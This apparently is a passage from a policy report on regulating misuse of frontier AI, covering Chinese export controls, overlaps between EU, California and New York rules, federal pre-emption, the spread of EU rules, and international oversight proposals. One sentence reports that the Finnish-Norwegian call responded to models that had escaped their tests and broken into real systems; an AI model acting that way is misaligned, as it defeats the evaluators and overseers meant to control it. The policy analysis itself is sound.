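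China may also start to control which models leave the country. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict installing certain models abroad. It exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology already public through open-source releases. Those are the two routes the Nigerian group would use. New open-source releases would go through a simplified licensing process, which could give Chinese officials a chance to ask about misuse before publication.

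### Overlaps, gaps and federal pre-emption

The laws reinforce one another most for the large American developers. A company can use much of the same framework in the EU and California. California requires it to publish the framework, whereas the EU Code often requires only a summary, so outsiders can check whether the company has made the same promises in both places. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may also make companies investigate serious incidents faster than the Code's deadline for a death would. A company that reported an incident to New York would find it hard to explain to the AI Office why it had not reported it there too, although none of these laws requires the two regulators to share information.

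Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, examine more than 40 laws and guidelines and warn that a single AI decision can break several at once, so penalties add up. With deliberate misuse, the more common problem is that no rule applies. The EU and state laws barely address a conventional attack that a person directs and that kills fewer than 50 people outside Europe. None of the four requires a provider to warn the government of the country where someone is planning an attack. None clearly makes a website responsible for hosting a model whose safeguards someone has removed.

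The state laws may not survive in their present form. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome and threatens to withhold some federal broadband funding from those states. A month later the department set up a task force for these lawsuits. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so overriding the state laws would require a court ruling or an act of Congress. From January 2027 a bill to override them would have to pass a House and Senate that Democrats won in November.

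If pre-emption succeeded without a federal replacement, the EU would have the only one of these laws that requires providers to reduce the risk of misuse by attackers in other countries. Large American developers would still have to meet its requirements for any model they sell in Europe. But California could no longer require them to publish their frameworks, so European officials would lose an independent way to check what those companies tell them.

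### Do EU rules spread?

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread without any treaty. Companies may follow the EU's rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making separate versions, and other governments may copy the rules into their own law.

The first form depends on how easily a company can treat Europeans differently. A developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training data, or trains its model to refuse, changes the model for everyone who uses those weights, in every country. Classifiers, identity checks and account monitoring run on the provider's computers, so the provider can vary them by country. Companies often use the same settings worldwide because it is simpler, but Article 55 requires them to do so only where weaker safeguards abroad would endanger the Union. People outside the Union can therefore rely more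 on safeguards trained into the model than on those the provider runs separately.

Even where developers apply the same safeguards everywhere, the EU may not be the reason. The leading American developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and the Code draws heavily on those frameworks.

In its review, the Elcano Royal Institute questions whether other governments will copy the AI Act. It argues that the Act leaves gaps on purpose because other EU laws fill them: the Digital Services Act covers some persuasive AI, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products, and a directive covers intimate images shared without consent. A country that copied only the AI Act would be left with those gaps, and few countries want to adopt all of the EU's digital laws.

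The argument is weaker for terrorism than for other misuse. Most countries already punish bombings, extortion and computer crime, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges all states to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A country that copied Article 55 would therefore have the criminal law that the Act relies on, though perhaps not the police to enforce it. The argument is stronger for online manipulation and for reports to the police. A host outside the EU, for instance, might have no duty to report threats to life like the one in the Digital Services Act.

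So far, governments have borrowed the Act's ideas more often than its text. The Elcano Royal Institute notes that India sees the Act's risk-based approach and centralised authority as a model, while some South African civil society groups warn against following Europe uncritically. California and New York, like the EU, rely on a computation threshold, published safety policies and incident reports, but both chose a higher threshold and smaller fines. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argues that the Code will be valuable for global governance. The Code is easier to borrow than the Act because another regulator could adopt its procedure for assessing misuse without adopting European market law.

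The EU's hesitation makes its rules a less attractive model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* account in which the Act went from blueprint to "cautionary tale" after delays, budget limits and worries about competitiveness. The European Commission had not decided whether to tighten regulation, partly because it feared the cost if other countries didn't follow, and those countries have the same reason to wait for one another.

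The Elcano Royal Institute recommends that the EU use periodic reviews to close the Act's gaps and stop presenting it as a ready-made blueprint. Foreign governments will also want to know whether the Act prevents harm, which nobody can show after four months of enforcement. Evidence that the AI Office had made a model measurably less useful to attackers would be a better argument for the Act than the size of the European market.

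### Calls for international oversight

Several governments now want an arrangement that doesn't depend on other countries copying EU law. On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an initiative led by Finland and Norway and signed by leaders or ministers from 20 countries and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. By early November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

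The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. This wording commits the signatories only to looking into such an institution, although press reports describe it as a demand for a monitoring body.

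The text was a response to models that had escaped their tests and broken into real systems, and it does not mention terrorists or criminals. Its second part could still help in the Nigerian example. Other governments might learn from shared incident reports what an armed group had learned to do with a model, and access to evaluators would let a country without a testing institute find out which models posed the greatest danger to it. Kenya and South Africa were among the first signatories, but Nigeria was not.

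The United States and China were also missing from the first list. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, acknowledged that the US government opposes international regulation, which it considers bad for innovation, and promised to keep trying. President Trump has called AI's existential risks a "hoax". Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the most capable models, so an institution without those countries could set standards but would have few developers within its members' jurisdiction to inspect.

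France took a different approach and invited companies to sign alongside governments. Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, describes a declaration in Paris on 9 November in which governments and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed this Paris Call, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The declaration provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It adds little for a company that already follows the EU Code, except the sharing of warnings beyond Europe.

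Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. According to Uuk, the civil society groups behind November's open letter want the EU to support it. The EU is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make Washington more receptive. Von der Leyen expects work with Congress to take time. Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but the president negotiates treaties, so the election doesn't remove the main obstacle.

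A narrower agreement might do more about armed groups in the meantime. Governments could each name a contact point, and providers could agree to alert a country's contact when they ban someone who appears to be planning an attack there. This would not require a common definition of systemic risk or a new institution, and American companies could take part without waiting for their government to sign a treaty. However, a government could call its critics terrorists and use the channel to find them. Providers would therefore have to limit alerts to credible plans to kill or injure people, decide for themselves what to send, and refuse requests for information about anyone else.
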